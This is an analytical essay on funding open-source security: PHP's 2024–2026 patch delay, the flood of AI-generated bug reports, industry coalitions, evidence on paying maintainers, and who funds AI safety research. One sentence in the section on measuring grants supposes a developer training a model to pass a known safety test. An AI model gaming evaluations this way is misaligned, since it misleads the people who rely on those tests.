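Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October while they installed the patches. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, counted millions of hacking attempts. Barron told Reuters that the foundation had no evidence that anyone had used the flaws before they became public, or against patched sites.

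Many sites may never install the patch, because the project issues patches only for version 8.2 and later. VirusTotal, a Google service that analyses security threats, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might go without a patch. Paying the people who write PHP would not update those systems, whose owners would have to move to a newer version themselves.

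Delivering the patch also depended on volunteers. Ondřej Surý, a Czech volunteer, maintains the tools that millions of administrators use to update PHP quickly, according to *Ceux qui font tenir l'internet* (Guillaud, 2026), which cites a profile in The Atlantic. Surý is not in the October count, which covered neither PHP nor those tools.

The October patch was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that by 19 November the project had patched seven more critical flaws that could let attackers run code on a server, one of which came from a gap in the October patch. This may partly vindicate the developers who had hesitated in 2024 for fear of making a wrong choice. It may also simply mean that more people were examining the code.

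### Process or money

The foundation called the two-year delay "a structural failure" and blamed the security team's decision-making and lack of resources. These two explanations need some care, because they point to different remedies. The foundation was also asking companies for money in the same post, so it had a reason to stress the lack of resources. It had no such reason to criticise the team's decision-making, which makes that admission more believable.

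The details support the admission. In 2024 the team had several possible repairs but could not choose among them, because each moved some of the burden onto others, whether owners of old websites or extension developers. More programmers would only have added options. The team has since made two changes that cost very little. It has begun to decide by majority, and a serious flaw whose repair is stuck should now reach the foundation's leadership much sooner.

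Resources still mattered. A team with more people who understood PHP's memory management could have looked for an attack in 2024, and a proven attack would have forced a decision, as it did in August 2026. The agency's grant had paid for an audit, which ends with a list of problems, and nobody had set money aside to follow up a vague suspicion that wasn't on the list. Once there was proof, several people with paid time finished the repair in 71 days, and the foundation says this would have been impossible without its funding. But the proof and the full-time effort came at the same time, so the speed can't be put down to money alone.

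Quintin, who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that because PHP depends on a few volunteers, corporations should give open-source projects both money and people. That description fits xz better than PHP, which already had paid contractors in 2024. One of them found the first signs of the flaw, but PHP didn't have enough contractors to keep someone on an unproven problem, and it had no rule for ending an argument.

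### Cheap to find, slow to check

Until recently, it took a skilled person weeks to find a serious flaw in a major open-source project, which limited how many reports a maintainer received. A machine can now do it in minutes, according to Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter that a group of technology companies and banks published in June 2026. The work of checking a report has not shrunk nearly as much. Somebody still has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, and write or review a fix that doesn't break other people's programs.

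OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70, the project told Poireault (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, 2026). If each takes three hours to check, nine take 27 hours a month, which one person can fit around other work. Seventy take 210 hours, more than the 160 or so that a full-time employee works in a month. OpenSSL has enough staff to handle this, but most of the one-person projects in the October count do not have even one full-time employee.

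Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that between 1 July and the middle of October the team published 15 vulnerabilities and closed 106 reports that were invalid, were duplicates or could not be reproduced. The team closed about seven such reports for every flaw it published, and it still had a backlog. Long, dramatic reports waste the team's time. Ruling out a hallucinated crash takes the team as long as confirming a real bug, though sending the false report takes almost no effort.

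Bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a real flaw, make sense when finding flaws is the scarce part of the work. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer program built into countless devices, permanently ended its bounty in January 2026 because of a flood of poor AI-generated reports. With AI, anyone could try for the reward with almost no effort, but curl's developers had to spend time on each failed attempt.

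The quality of the reports then improved. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Stenberg said curl no longer got worthless AI reports and was receiving more and more very good ones, almost all written with the help of AI. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of OpenSSF, the successor to the Core Infrastructure Initiative, told Poireault that the change came in the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders access to much stronger models. This helps users, because the flaws were already in the software, but it doesn't reduce the maintainers' work. They can close a worthless report once they have checked it, but they have to write a fix for a good one.

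Many of the good reports also describe the same flaws. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said the private security mailing list for its kernel, the core of the system, was "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same bugs. Three organisations reported the same underlying fault in PHP within two weeks. Their reports revealed different attacks, but past a certain point, extra spending on searches finds the same flaws again.

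Ordinary contributions have grown as well. The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about one in four of the code changes they receive are low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers of those projects worried most about burnout. These estimates combine bad contributions with AI-written ones, some of which may be fine, and they come from people who are tired of reviewing. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar warning from writers for the ACM, an association of computer scientists, who add that many projects lack reliable funding for maintenance.

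AI can also make checking less work. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use it to help vet contributions. Developers who use it say it cuts review time by more than 40%, although about one in five say it slows them down on the hardest tasks. PHP's security team uses Daybreak Red, a restricted OpenAI model for security research, to test whether a reported attack works and to group reports with the same cause. A person still makes every decision. If models become reliable enough to check reports and write repairs on their own, the backlog could shrink quickly. Somebody would still have to decide whose programs a repair may break, which is what the PHP team got stuck on in 2024.

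### Who pays for the response

By Poireault's count, companies announced at least five projects or coalitions in two months of 2026 to deal with the flood of reports. Others gave money directly or promised it. The main efforts differ in who pays and what the money buys.

| Response | Who pays | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Grants through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF (March 2026) | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, $12.5 million in total | Help for maintainers in sorting and repairing what automated tools find |
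| Lightwell (May 2026) | IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat | Repairs to open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers run |
| Akrites (June 2026) | 19 participants, in engineers' time or in money | A shared incident-response team, and repairs to packages that nobody maintains |
| Patch the Planet (2026) | OpenAI | Audits of open-source projects, including Calif's audit of PHP |
| Package-registry pledge (September 2026) | GitHub, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Sonatype and others | Running costs and security of the sites that distribute open-source packages |

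Lightwell has by far the largest announced budget, $5 billion according to Poireault, which is 400 times the sum the Linux Foundation announced in March. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two sums may cover different periods or kinds of spending. Still, the theory of public goods predicts such a difference. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that Lightwell's mission is to meet the needs of the company's enterprise customers where the package versions they use are at risk. Those customers pay Red Hat, so it can recover its costs. Other users of the same packages benefit when Red Hat sends its repairs back to the original projects, but no customer pays for Lightwell on their behalf.

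The $12.5 million went to security work shared across projects. Alpha-Omega pays for audits and places security experts inside open-source projects, and OpenSSF works with maintainers across many of them. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's leading developers, warned in the announcement that "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He thought the useful part was OpenSSF's staff, who could help overworked maintainers sort the reports. PHP's experience supports this, since it got access through Alpha-Omega to a restricted model that a volunteer project could hardly have obtained alone.

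Akrites tries to reduce the number of reports that reach maintainers. Its participants include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, NVIDIA, Citi and JPMorganChase. They are to coordinate in one confidential place, and a single team will deal with each maintainer, so that dozens of companies don't scan the same library and file separate reports. If a critical package has no maintainer, Akrites will act as the last resort. This may be its most valuable promise for a project like xz, but it applies only when no maintainer is left, and Collin was still maintaining xz in 2022. The participants also promised no minimum contribution. Each chooses whether to lend engineers, build repairs or pay others to do the work, so a company can join and give little.

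Members may still have a reason to contribute, because a company inside Akrites presumably learns about flaws in its own software before the public does. This would be one of Olson's selective incentives. But telling more companies about unrepaired flaws makes a leak more likely, as the letter's signatories acknowledged. They called confidentiality non-negotiable. Four months later, the PHP Foundation accused one of them, Chainguard, of breaking the PHP embargo.

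GitHub and Microsoft tested another way of sparing maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which the two companies sifted thousands of unchecked findings from AI tools and privately sent only 99 reports to six open-source projects. This moves the work of checking from the maintainer to the party that ran the search, which can decide how much to look for. Checking is expensive, and a company that sends unchecked findings avoids that expense. Some companies couldn't take part. Quincy Castro, the head of security at Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had contacted Chainguard about flaws they had found using AI but were not equipped to repair.

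Coordination among the coalitions could become a problem, since a maintainer who was promised one partner may now hear from several. Chainguard launched its own project, Athena, in mid-June, days before it signed the Akrites letter. In July, NVIDIA started an Open Secure AI Alliance and the US government announced Gold Eagle, its own clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.

Costs are different for package registries, the sites (such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python) from which developers' computers automatically fetch open-source code. *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that they serve trillions of downloads a year and that the number grows by 30% to 50% annually. OpenSSF expects AI to add to the load and forecasts three to five times as many publications, because each repaired flaw requires a new version. The code in a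 registry is a public good, but the service is not, since each download uses some capacity and a registry could refuse or charge a company that makes millions of them. Registries could therefore charge heavy users, which was never possible with OpenSSL's code. The companies that signed the September pledge chose to promise support instead. Several of them already run registries (npm belongs to GitHub, and Sonatype operates Maven Central for Java), so they have a direct interest in persuading other large users to share the cost.

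AI companies now pay for part of this. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, and Google and Google DeepMind share a parent company, so the $12.5 million came from five corporate groups, all of which develop frontier models or sell access to them. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Akrites letter, and OpenAI runs Patch the Planet. They have their own reasons to help. Their products run on open-source software, and their models have made its flaws much easier to find, so a wave of attacks would damage their reputations. Giving a project access to a model also costs the AI company far less than the project would pay for comparable expert help.

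PHP's security team gets Daybreak Red through OpenAI's support for open-source maintainers, so open-source security depends partly on the same surplus as AI safety research. If OpenAI could no longer afford that support, the team would have to pay for a model or sort its backlog by hand, while the people sending it reports would still have their own models.

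## Whether paying maintainers makes software safer

Open-source projects now receive money from AI companies, other businesses, governments and individual users. If the AI companies stopped paying, the effect would depend on how much security their money buys. Researchers have found that funding often goes together with better security habits and more work on the code, but they have almost no direct evidence that it prevents attacks.

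### Funded and unfunded projects

*O$$ Security* (Meyers and Brackett, 2024), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examined the 1,000 most popular packages on each of PyPI and npm. It used one program to look for signs of funding and another, OpenSSF's Scorecard, to score each project from 0 to 10. Scorecard runs 18 automatic checks, such as whether somebody reviews changes before they are merged, whether the project uses fuzzing and whether it has been active recently.

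| Source of funding | Average mark, PyPI | Average mark, npm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any | 5.58 | 4.26 |
| GitHub Sponsors, paid to an individual developer | 5.52 | 4.31 |
| GitHub Sponsors, paid to the project's organisation | 6.01 | 5.68 |
| Open Collective | 6.36 | 5.42 |
| Tidelift | 6.55 | 4.34 |

Meyers and Brackett's short answer to whether more money brings better security is "kind of". On PyPI, every kind of funding in the table was associated with a higher score. On npm, funded projects overall scored no better than the others, though projects with Open Collective funding or sponsorship of the whole organisation scored more than a point higher.

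Their breakdown by number of funders makes the PyPI result look weaker. The 214 PyPI projects with one source of funding averaged 5.25, hardly more than projects with none, while the 60 with two sources averaged 6.41. A project with several funders is probably already well known and well run. Meyers and Brackett accept that funding may go to good projects at least as much as it improves them, and data from a single point in time can't separate the two effects.

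The npm projects that Tidelift paid scored 6.5 points higher than unfunded ones on having a security policy. Tidelift's terms require a policy, and a file with the right name passes the check. The paid projects scored lower on automated testing and on tools that keep dependencies up to date, so the two groups' overall scores were almost the same.

Tidelift also followed 26 projects for twenty months while paying them to improve particular Scorecard marks. Their marks rose steadily, while those of a loosely defined comparison group stayed level or fell. This is better evidence that the money came before the improvement, but it comes from the company that paid, and it shows only that maintainers will raise a mark when paid to do so. Without the payments, 55% of the paid maintainers were either neutral about continuing the work or unlikely to continue.

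### Activity after the money arrives

The German government's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for specified maintenance work under contract. *Measuring the Invisible* (2026), by Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the agency, estimates the effect of this funding on 12 code repositories belonging to PyPI, curl, RubyGems (the Ruby language's package system) and the programming language Fortran. It estimates what would have happened without the contracts by using each funded repository's own past and 62 unfunded repositories that a similar number of other projects relied on.

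The funded repositories had 144% more code changes than this estimate, 176% more accepted proposals for changes and 249% more newly reported issues. The number of contributors did not change measurably, so the existing developers apparently did a good deal more work. Closed issues rose by about 127% and releases fell by about half, but neither estimate was precise enough to rule out chance. All these figures have wide margins of error, and Domenech Burin treats them as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. None of them measures security, and the rise in reported issues could reflect either more interest from users or a growing backlog.

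Small donations have a poorer record. *How to Not Get Rich* (Overney, Meinicke and colleagues, 2020) found 25,885 projects on GitHub that asked for donations. It compared activity before and after donations in projects that received them, and found no clear evidence that the money made a difference. Few projects raised enough to pay a full-time engineer. Many of the successful ones didn't spend what they had, and others spent it on travel, web hosting or personal expenses.

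*Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found that developers on GitHub Sponsors made more code changes for a short time after sponsorship began, but the long-run effect was slightly negative. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (Hiltz and Ghaleb, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues that found sponsorship was associated with more activity. Hiltz and Ghaleb counted 40,549 accounts that give money and 7,343 that receive it, but they can't yet match changes in money to changes in work because GitHub keeps no history of how many sponsors each developer had.

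Simple comparisons can overstate the effect of sponsorship in two ways. According to *GitHub Sponsors* (2022), developers who find sponsors are more active than those who look for them without success. *My GitHub Sponsors profile is live!* (2024) found that developers are busier than usual in the week when someone advertises their sponsorship page on Twitter. A before-and-after study that starts in that week may count an increase in work that had already begun as an effect of the money.

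The agency's contracts start at €50,000 and specify the work to be done, whereas a donation of a few dollars a month isn't tied to any particular work. This may explain why the contracts seem to increase activity and donations mostly don't, although the studies also used different methods on very different projects.

### Why nobody can say how many attacks money prevents

Attacks are the outcome that matters, but they are too rare to measure in studies as small as the German one, which had 12 repositories. Suppose attackers exploit a serious flaw in 2% of important projects each year, and funding halves that to 1%. A study would need to follow about 2,300 funded projects and as many unfunded ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

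Researchers therefore measure something more common, such as reported vulnerabilities, but these counts can mislead. Reports of vulnerabilities in OpenSSL rose sharply after Heartbleed because people were finding old mistakes. Domenech Burin (2026), in *Building a Method*, makes the same point about published vulnerabilities in general, and adds that fewer code changes may mean that a project needs less maintenance. To deal with this, the agency chooses measures to suit each contract. For curl, which it paid to work through 122 known bugs, it looks at closed issues and how long they took to resolve. For Fortran's package registry, it looks at how quickly users get a response.

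Choosing comparable unfunded projects is just as difficult. The best comparison would be with projects that missed out on a contract only because the money ran short. The agency has a list of these projects, but they never agreed to let researchers use their data. Other funders may also be paying the same project. Interviews are awkward too, because a maintainer asked what would show the project's long-term health may take the question as a demand to prove that the money was well spent.

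Funders can also end up paying for work that people would have done for free. If a maintainer who gave a project ten unpaid hours a week is now paid for the same ten hours, the project gains no extra work, although the maintainer may be able to keep going for longer. The German contracts seem to have added work, since activity rose. But the number of contributors did not rise, so the extra hours probably came from the same people, who may have spent less time on other open-source projects. Domenech Burin did not track their work elsewhere.

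### Which projects to support

Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, study where support would have the widest effect. They mapped 718,750 PyPI packages and the roughly two million dependencies between them. In their model, the benefit of supporting a package is the rise in its maintenance score multiplied by the number of packages that rely on it, directly or indirectly. Raising the score from 4 to 10 for a package with 1,000 dependents gives a benefit of 6,000. Raising it from 9 to 10 for a package with 5,000 dependents gives 5,000, so the model ranks the less widely used package first.

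730 packages, or 0.1% of the total, accounted for 80% of the possible benefit. GitHub Sponsors reached 28 times that many packages but only 28% of the benefit. Tidelift's 277 fully supported packages accounted for 23%, and the 97 that receive money through Ecosyste.ms, a service that pools donations for widely used packages, accounted for 26%. Of the 730 packages, 43% had a single maintainer. Nearly all of the 730 listed a contact address, but only a third linked to a donation page, so a funder would often have to write to the maintainer to arrange payment.

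The model simulates support by setting each package's score to the maximum, and does not estimate what the money would achieve. The score comes from Scorecard's check for activity in the past 90 days, so a small, finished library that needs no changes gets a low score, and the model may recommend paying someone to work on it. Tsakpinis and colleagues' list is therefore more useful for finding packages worth examining than for deciding how much to give them.

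### Salaries, audits, bounties and tools

Of the four, paying people for regular maintenance has the best support, from the German contracts, from the clean-up at OpenSSL once it had full-time developers, and also in funders' own reports. Alpha-Omega's *Alpha Omega Grantee Outcomes By Investment 2023* (2024) describes a project that had only been reacting to problems until it hired a security engineer, after which it handled more security updates and automated more of the work. OpenSSF committed $400,000 through Alpha-Omega to the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, for a similar post and an audit. These reports are good evidence that salaries increase the amount of security work, but they don't measure the effect on attacks.

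Audits reliably find flaws, but someone then has to repair them. OpenSSF reports that in 2025 Alpha-Omega put $5.8 million into 14 projects and completed more than 60 audits and other engagements, but these figures don't measure how much safer the projects became. In one bug-finding effort described in the 2023 report, maintainers had accepted fixes for 25 of 79 security bugs (31%) by the time of writing, and may have accepted the rest later. PHP's audit raised a suspicion that nobody had money to investigate, so an audit grant should probably set aside part of its budget for repairs.

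Bug bounties pay people to report flaws, but the maintainer still has to fix them. Google paid more than $17 million in bounties in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, so it evidently thinks the reports are worth paying for, and it has plenty of engineers to handle them. Curl, which had few people to check reports, ended its bounty. The studies of funding do not test whether bounties reduce attacks.

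Code-scanning tools are cheap, and their results are easy to count. According to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale*, maintainers of the first 71 projects in its Secure Open Source Fund fixed more than 1,100 vulnerabilities flagged by its CodeQL scanner. They also published more than 50 new vulnerabilities, and 80% of the projects turned on at least three of GitHub's security features. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) describes 67 more projects, all used in building AI systems. GitHub has no comparison group, and some of its figures count the use of its own products.

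The only controlled experiment here tested rewards for good scanner results. In *Security Incentivization*, Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026) had 84 students in 14 teams write Android games. Eight teams could earn bonus marks for reducing the issues that three security scanners found, and six could earn the same bonus for general code quality. The security teams ended up with a median of about 5 issues per 100 lines of code, against 8 for the other teams. In the paper's regression, the security teams' code also grew significantly faster, which lowers the number of issues per line if the added code is simple, though Rass and colleagues say padding does not explain the result. The students worked for marks, and the researchers judged them by the same scanners that decided the bonus, so the experiment shows that people respond to a measured target, but not whether the games were harder to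 attack.

### The case for paying for finished patches

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that repair has become the scarce part of software security. They divide the cost of dealing with a flaw into five parts:

- producing possible findings
- checking whether they are real
- showing what an attacker could do with them
- preparing a fix, with tests and an explanation
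- the maintainer's own work of reviewing and releasing it

AI has made searching for bugs cheap. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of its Mythos model, which produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was at most $417 to $833.

The cost of checking is harder to reduce. Anthropic also sent Mozilla 112 reports about its Firefox browser, and 22 of them were vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert who costs $100 to $250 an hour needs between half an hour and two hours for each report. Checking all 112 would then cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each real vulnerability, which is at least as much as the search cost. At one hour each, maintainers would spend 112 hours checking the raw reports to find 22 flaws, but they would have only 22 reports to look at if the sender checked them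 first.

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers who work on their projects in the evenings. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that companies should analyse the open-source software they depend on, check their findings, and send maintainers only confirmed flaws, each with a way to reproduce it and a proposed patch. They would judge such a programme by the number of fixes accepted per hour of maintainers' time. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Grantee Outcomes by Investment* (2025) gives some support to this. It reports that many maintainers did not need money directly and preferred attention, feedback and contributions, and that they often ignored automated reports with no person behind them.

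It makes sense for whoever runs the search to do the checking, as in GitHub and Microsoft's pilot. The argument is less convincing on why companies would pay. Pesoli and colleagues say that companies that depend on a library have a direct incentive, but those companies could still free-ride on one another's patches. A company will pay to address the flaws that threaten it most, or when its customers cover the cost, as Red Hat's do.

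Finished patches also need review. Pesoli and colleagues point out that one patch that changes how a program behaves is manageable, but a hundred at once are very hard to understand, so each should come with an explanation of what it changes and might break. Such explanations would not have solved PHP's problem in 2024, when the team could not choose among its possible fixes.

### Measuring the results of alignment and evaluation grants

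A funder of AI safety work could write down, before a grant begins, what should change if the work succeeds, because it is easy to fall into counting papers, tests and audits. For a new test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, this might be the number of developers that run the test before releasing a model. The funder could also ask all applicants, including those it turns down, for permission to follow their progress, and draw lots between applicants it rates about equally. This would give it the comparison group that the German agency lacked. Paying for a high score on a known test would be a mistake, because a developer could train a model to pass it, much as Tidelift's projects could add a file to pass a Scorecard check.

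Pesoli and colleagues' measure is also useful for AI safety work. A safety method protects nobody until a developer's engineers build it into a model, and their time is limited. A funder could therefore ask how many of the methods it paid for are in use and how many hours engineers spent adopting them.

Other lessons from software apply poorly to AI safety. An engineer can confirm a vulnerability by making a program fail, then confirm the repair by trying again, but no similar check can show that a model will act as intended in untested situations. Researchers can compare thousands of open-source projects with public histories, but there are only a few frontier developers, and they do much of their work in private. Average results are also less useful for judging research into new methods, because one success in a hundred grants might be worth more than all the rest. Evaluation work is more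 like software maintenance, since tests need regular updating and a funder can count their users.

Having dependent companies pay for finished patches also works less well for AI models. A bank that finds a flaw in an open-source library can fix it itself. If it finds dangerous behaviour in a closed model, it can report the problem and add safeguards around its own use, but only the developer can retrain the model. The bank could retrain its own copy of an open-weight model, but everyone else would keep running the old version until they chose to switch. It could more easily help pay for shared tests, which often don't require access to a model's inner workings.

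## Who pays for AI safety work now

Nobody publishes a full account of spending on AI safety work. Frontier developers have their own safety teams but rarely say what they cost. Philanthropic funders are more open, and Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) collects most of their figures. Manifund, which runs a website where donors choose projects to support, is itself one of the funders listed. The bulletin describes many of its numbers as best guesses from public information.

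Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder. Its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives somewhat different figures from Manifund's because it counts a narrower set of grants.

| Payer | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | How firm the figures are | What the money rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams inside frontier developers | Unknown | Unknown | Not disclosed | Revenue and investors' capital |
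| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Public grant lists for 2025, its own forecast for 2026 | Mostly a fortune made at Facebook |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250m | Estimate | OpenAI shares |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Staff member's figure for 2025; 2026 is a target no longer on its website | Wealthy clients |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 2026 is an upper limit for all its causes | Unclear; it also invests for profit |
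| Astralis Foundation | Unknown | $100m | Target from a job advertisement | More than a dozen donors, none of them major AI companies or their staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Disclosed | Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45m | Its own forecast | Tallinn, Moskovitz and smaller donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Estimates | Several donors |
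| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Disclosed for 2025, estimate for 2026 | A fortune made at Google |
| BlueDot Impact, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund | $7m | $33m | Mostly estimates | Mixed donors |
| Industry funds | Small | Small | The Frontier Model Forum's fund began in 2023 with just over $10m | Developers' budgets |
| Governments | Partial | Partial | A British-led research pool holds over £27m; AI institutes' budgets come on top | Taxes, plus company and charitable money in the British pool |

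The thirteen philanthropic funders gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because Coefficient Giving also funds BlueDot, but Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to matter much. The 2026 figure also includes commitments that will take several years to pay out. Even so, giving is growing, and one funder accounts for nearly half of the growth. Coefficient Giving says it committed $352 million in August 2026, as much as in all of 2025.

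### What developers spend on their own teams

The first row of the table could be larger than all the others combined, or much smaller. Outsiders can estimate it only roughly, from staff counts or promises of computing power.

Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If 5% of them worked on safety, and each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing time, safety work would cost $265 million a year. If 20% did, at $3 million each, it would cost nearly $3.2 billion. The second estimate is twelve times the first, and an outsider has no good reason to prefer either set of assumptions.

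Better data on staff would not fully solve this, because people disagree about which jobs count as safety work. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its research on safety and interpretability (the study of how models work inside) in-house because the research has for-profit value as well as public benefit. A company could count all or none of the salary of an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, depending on whether it wanted to look responsible or lean.

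Promises of computing power have a worse record. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team working on controlling AI systems smarter than people 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. It dissolved the team ten months later, and former staff told reporters that the team had never received anything like that share. Even when a company keeps such a promise, the cost to the company is hard to estimate. Manifund lists an NVIDIA commitment of computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on AI agents, but NVIDIA makes the chips, so its own cost is probably well below that value.

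### Current profit and expected profit

For years, developers paid for safety research with investors' money. This is the main argument against the second premise if "surplus" means only current profit. Investors are still funding the industry. Generative-AI firms raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about twice the total for all of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic is an example of how little an outsider can learn from a profit figure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the company's filing ahead of its public share sale in November. The accounts show a loss of about $80 billion because a rise in the share price forced the company to revalue notes that convert into shares. Its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. In the third quarter it had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating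 profit of about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%. At that rate it takes in the whole 2026 budget of the thirteen philanthropic funders in about ten days.

Before the share sale, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it. A safety budget of $1 billion a year would be about 1.5% of its revenue, and its cash could cover that budget for more than a century. So even several bad years would not force Anthropic to cut its safety team.

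However, the company also needs this cash for computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy it at roughly $800 billion, six times what the company had in the bank. Anthropic can meet them only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money, and both depend on people expecting large profits later. If those expectations collapsed, every budget in the company would compete with the computing bills. Safety funding therefore depends less on current profit and more on expected profit than the premise suggests. Expected profit can also disappear faster, since investors may change their minds in a week.

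### Coefficient Giving and the money behind it

Most of the money Coefficient Giving gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their fortune came from Facebook's advertising business, so this funding appears to be the field's best protection against an AI crash, but three things weaken it.

Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to AsiaOne, a spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit, and the size of the stake and the use of the money are not public. The shares may already support AI safety grants, or may do so later.

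Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year, and had committed another $150 million to biosecurity by September, besides its grants for global health and farm animals. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, implies that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion in March 2026, and no one can spend a tenth of a fortune every year for long. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors in 2025, but it still seems to need a growing fortune or new donors to keep spending at this rate.

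Coefficient Giving says it is preparing for a possible wave of new philanthropic money, and it hopes that paying organisations to grow now will make them ready to use that money well. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, got $160 million. The expectation of AI wealth helps to set the size of these grants, whichever assets pay for them. If the new money never arrives, organisations will already have hired staff in anticipation of it.

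A safety group can have several funders whose money comes from the same few people. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the main backers of FAR.AI, a safety research group. SFF's money used to come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its main 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz, the main funder of Coefficient Giving, is paying $29 million. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* (2026). A research group with grants from SFF and Coefficient Giving therefore depends heavily on two people who have both owned part of Anthropic.

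Manifund reports that when Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI companies, it now gives the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. This removes a conflict of interest but leaves the donors' own wealth just as exposed to AI profits.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has almost all of its wealth in the company. At the end of 2025 it held equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes it the richest charity in the United States. Writing as chair of OpenAI's board, Bret Taylor says in *Built to benefit everyone* that the stake will be worth more the better the company does, and that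 this will pay for the Foundation's work.

Very little of the money has reached safety research so far. The Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it owned. Almost all of it went to 208 community groups for purposes such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025). In October 2026 a second round gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits for community services, the arts and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

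The OpenAI Foundation's plans are much larger. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", with no time frame, according to Fortune (2026). In an update on the Foundation, OpenAI then promised at least $1 billion over the following year, spread across those two areas, jobs and community programmes. At $1 billion a year, the full commitment would take 25 years. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, drawing on The New York Times, reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million.

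AI resilience covers protection against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people, so only some of it is safety work in the sense used here. In June the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of such grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 is extrapolated from that figure, and the amount for alignment and evaluation work could easily be half as much.

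A fall in OpenAI's value might not matter much to the OpenAI Foundation, because it spends so little of what it has. An 80% drop would cut its holdings from $167 billion to about $33 billion, which is still 133 times $250 million. The harder part would be turning shares into cash. Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that much of the Foundation's wealth exists on paper, and a crash is a bad time to look for buyers. The Foundation's board also controls the company and might be reluctant to sell shares while the company was struggling to raise money.

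### Pledges at Anthropic

Anthropic's promised giving is on a similar scale, though hardly any of it has been paid and much of it may go to other causes. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) breaks down these promises.

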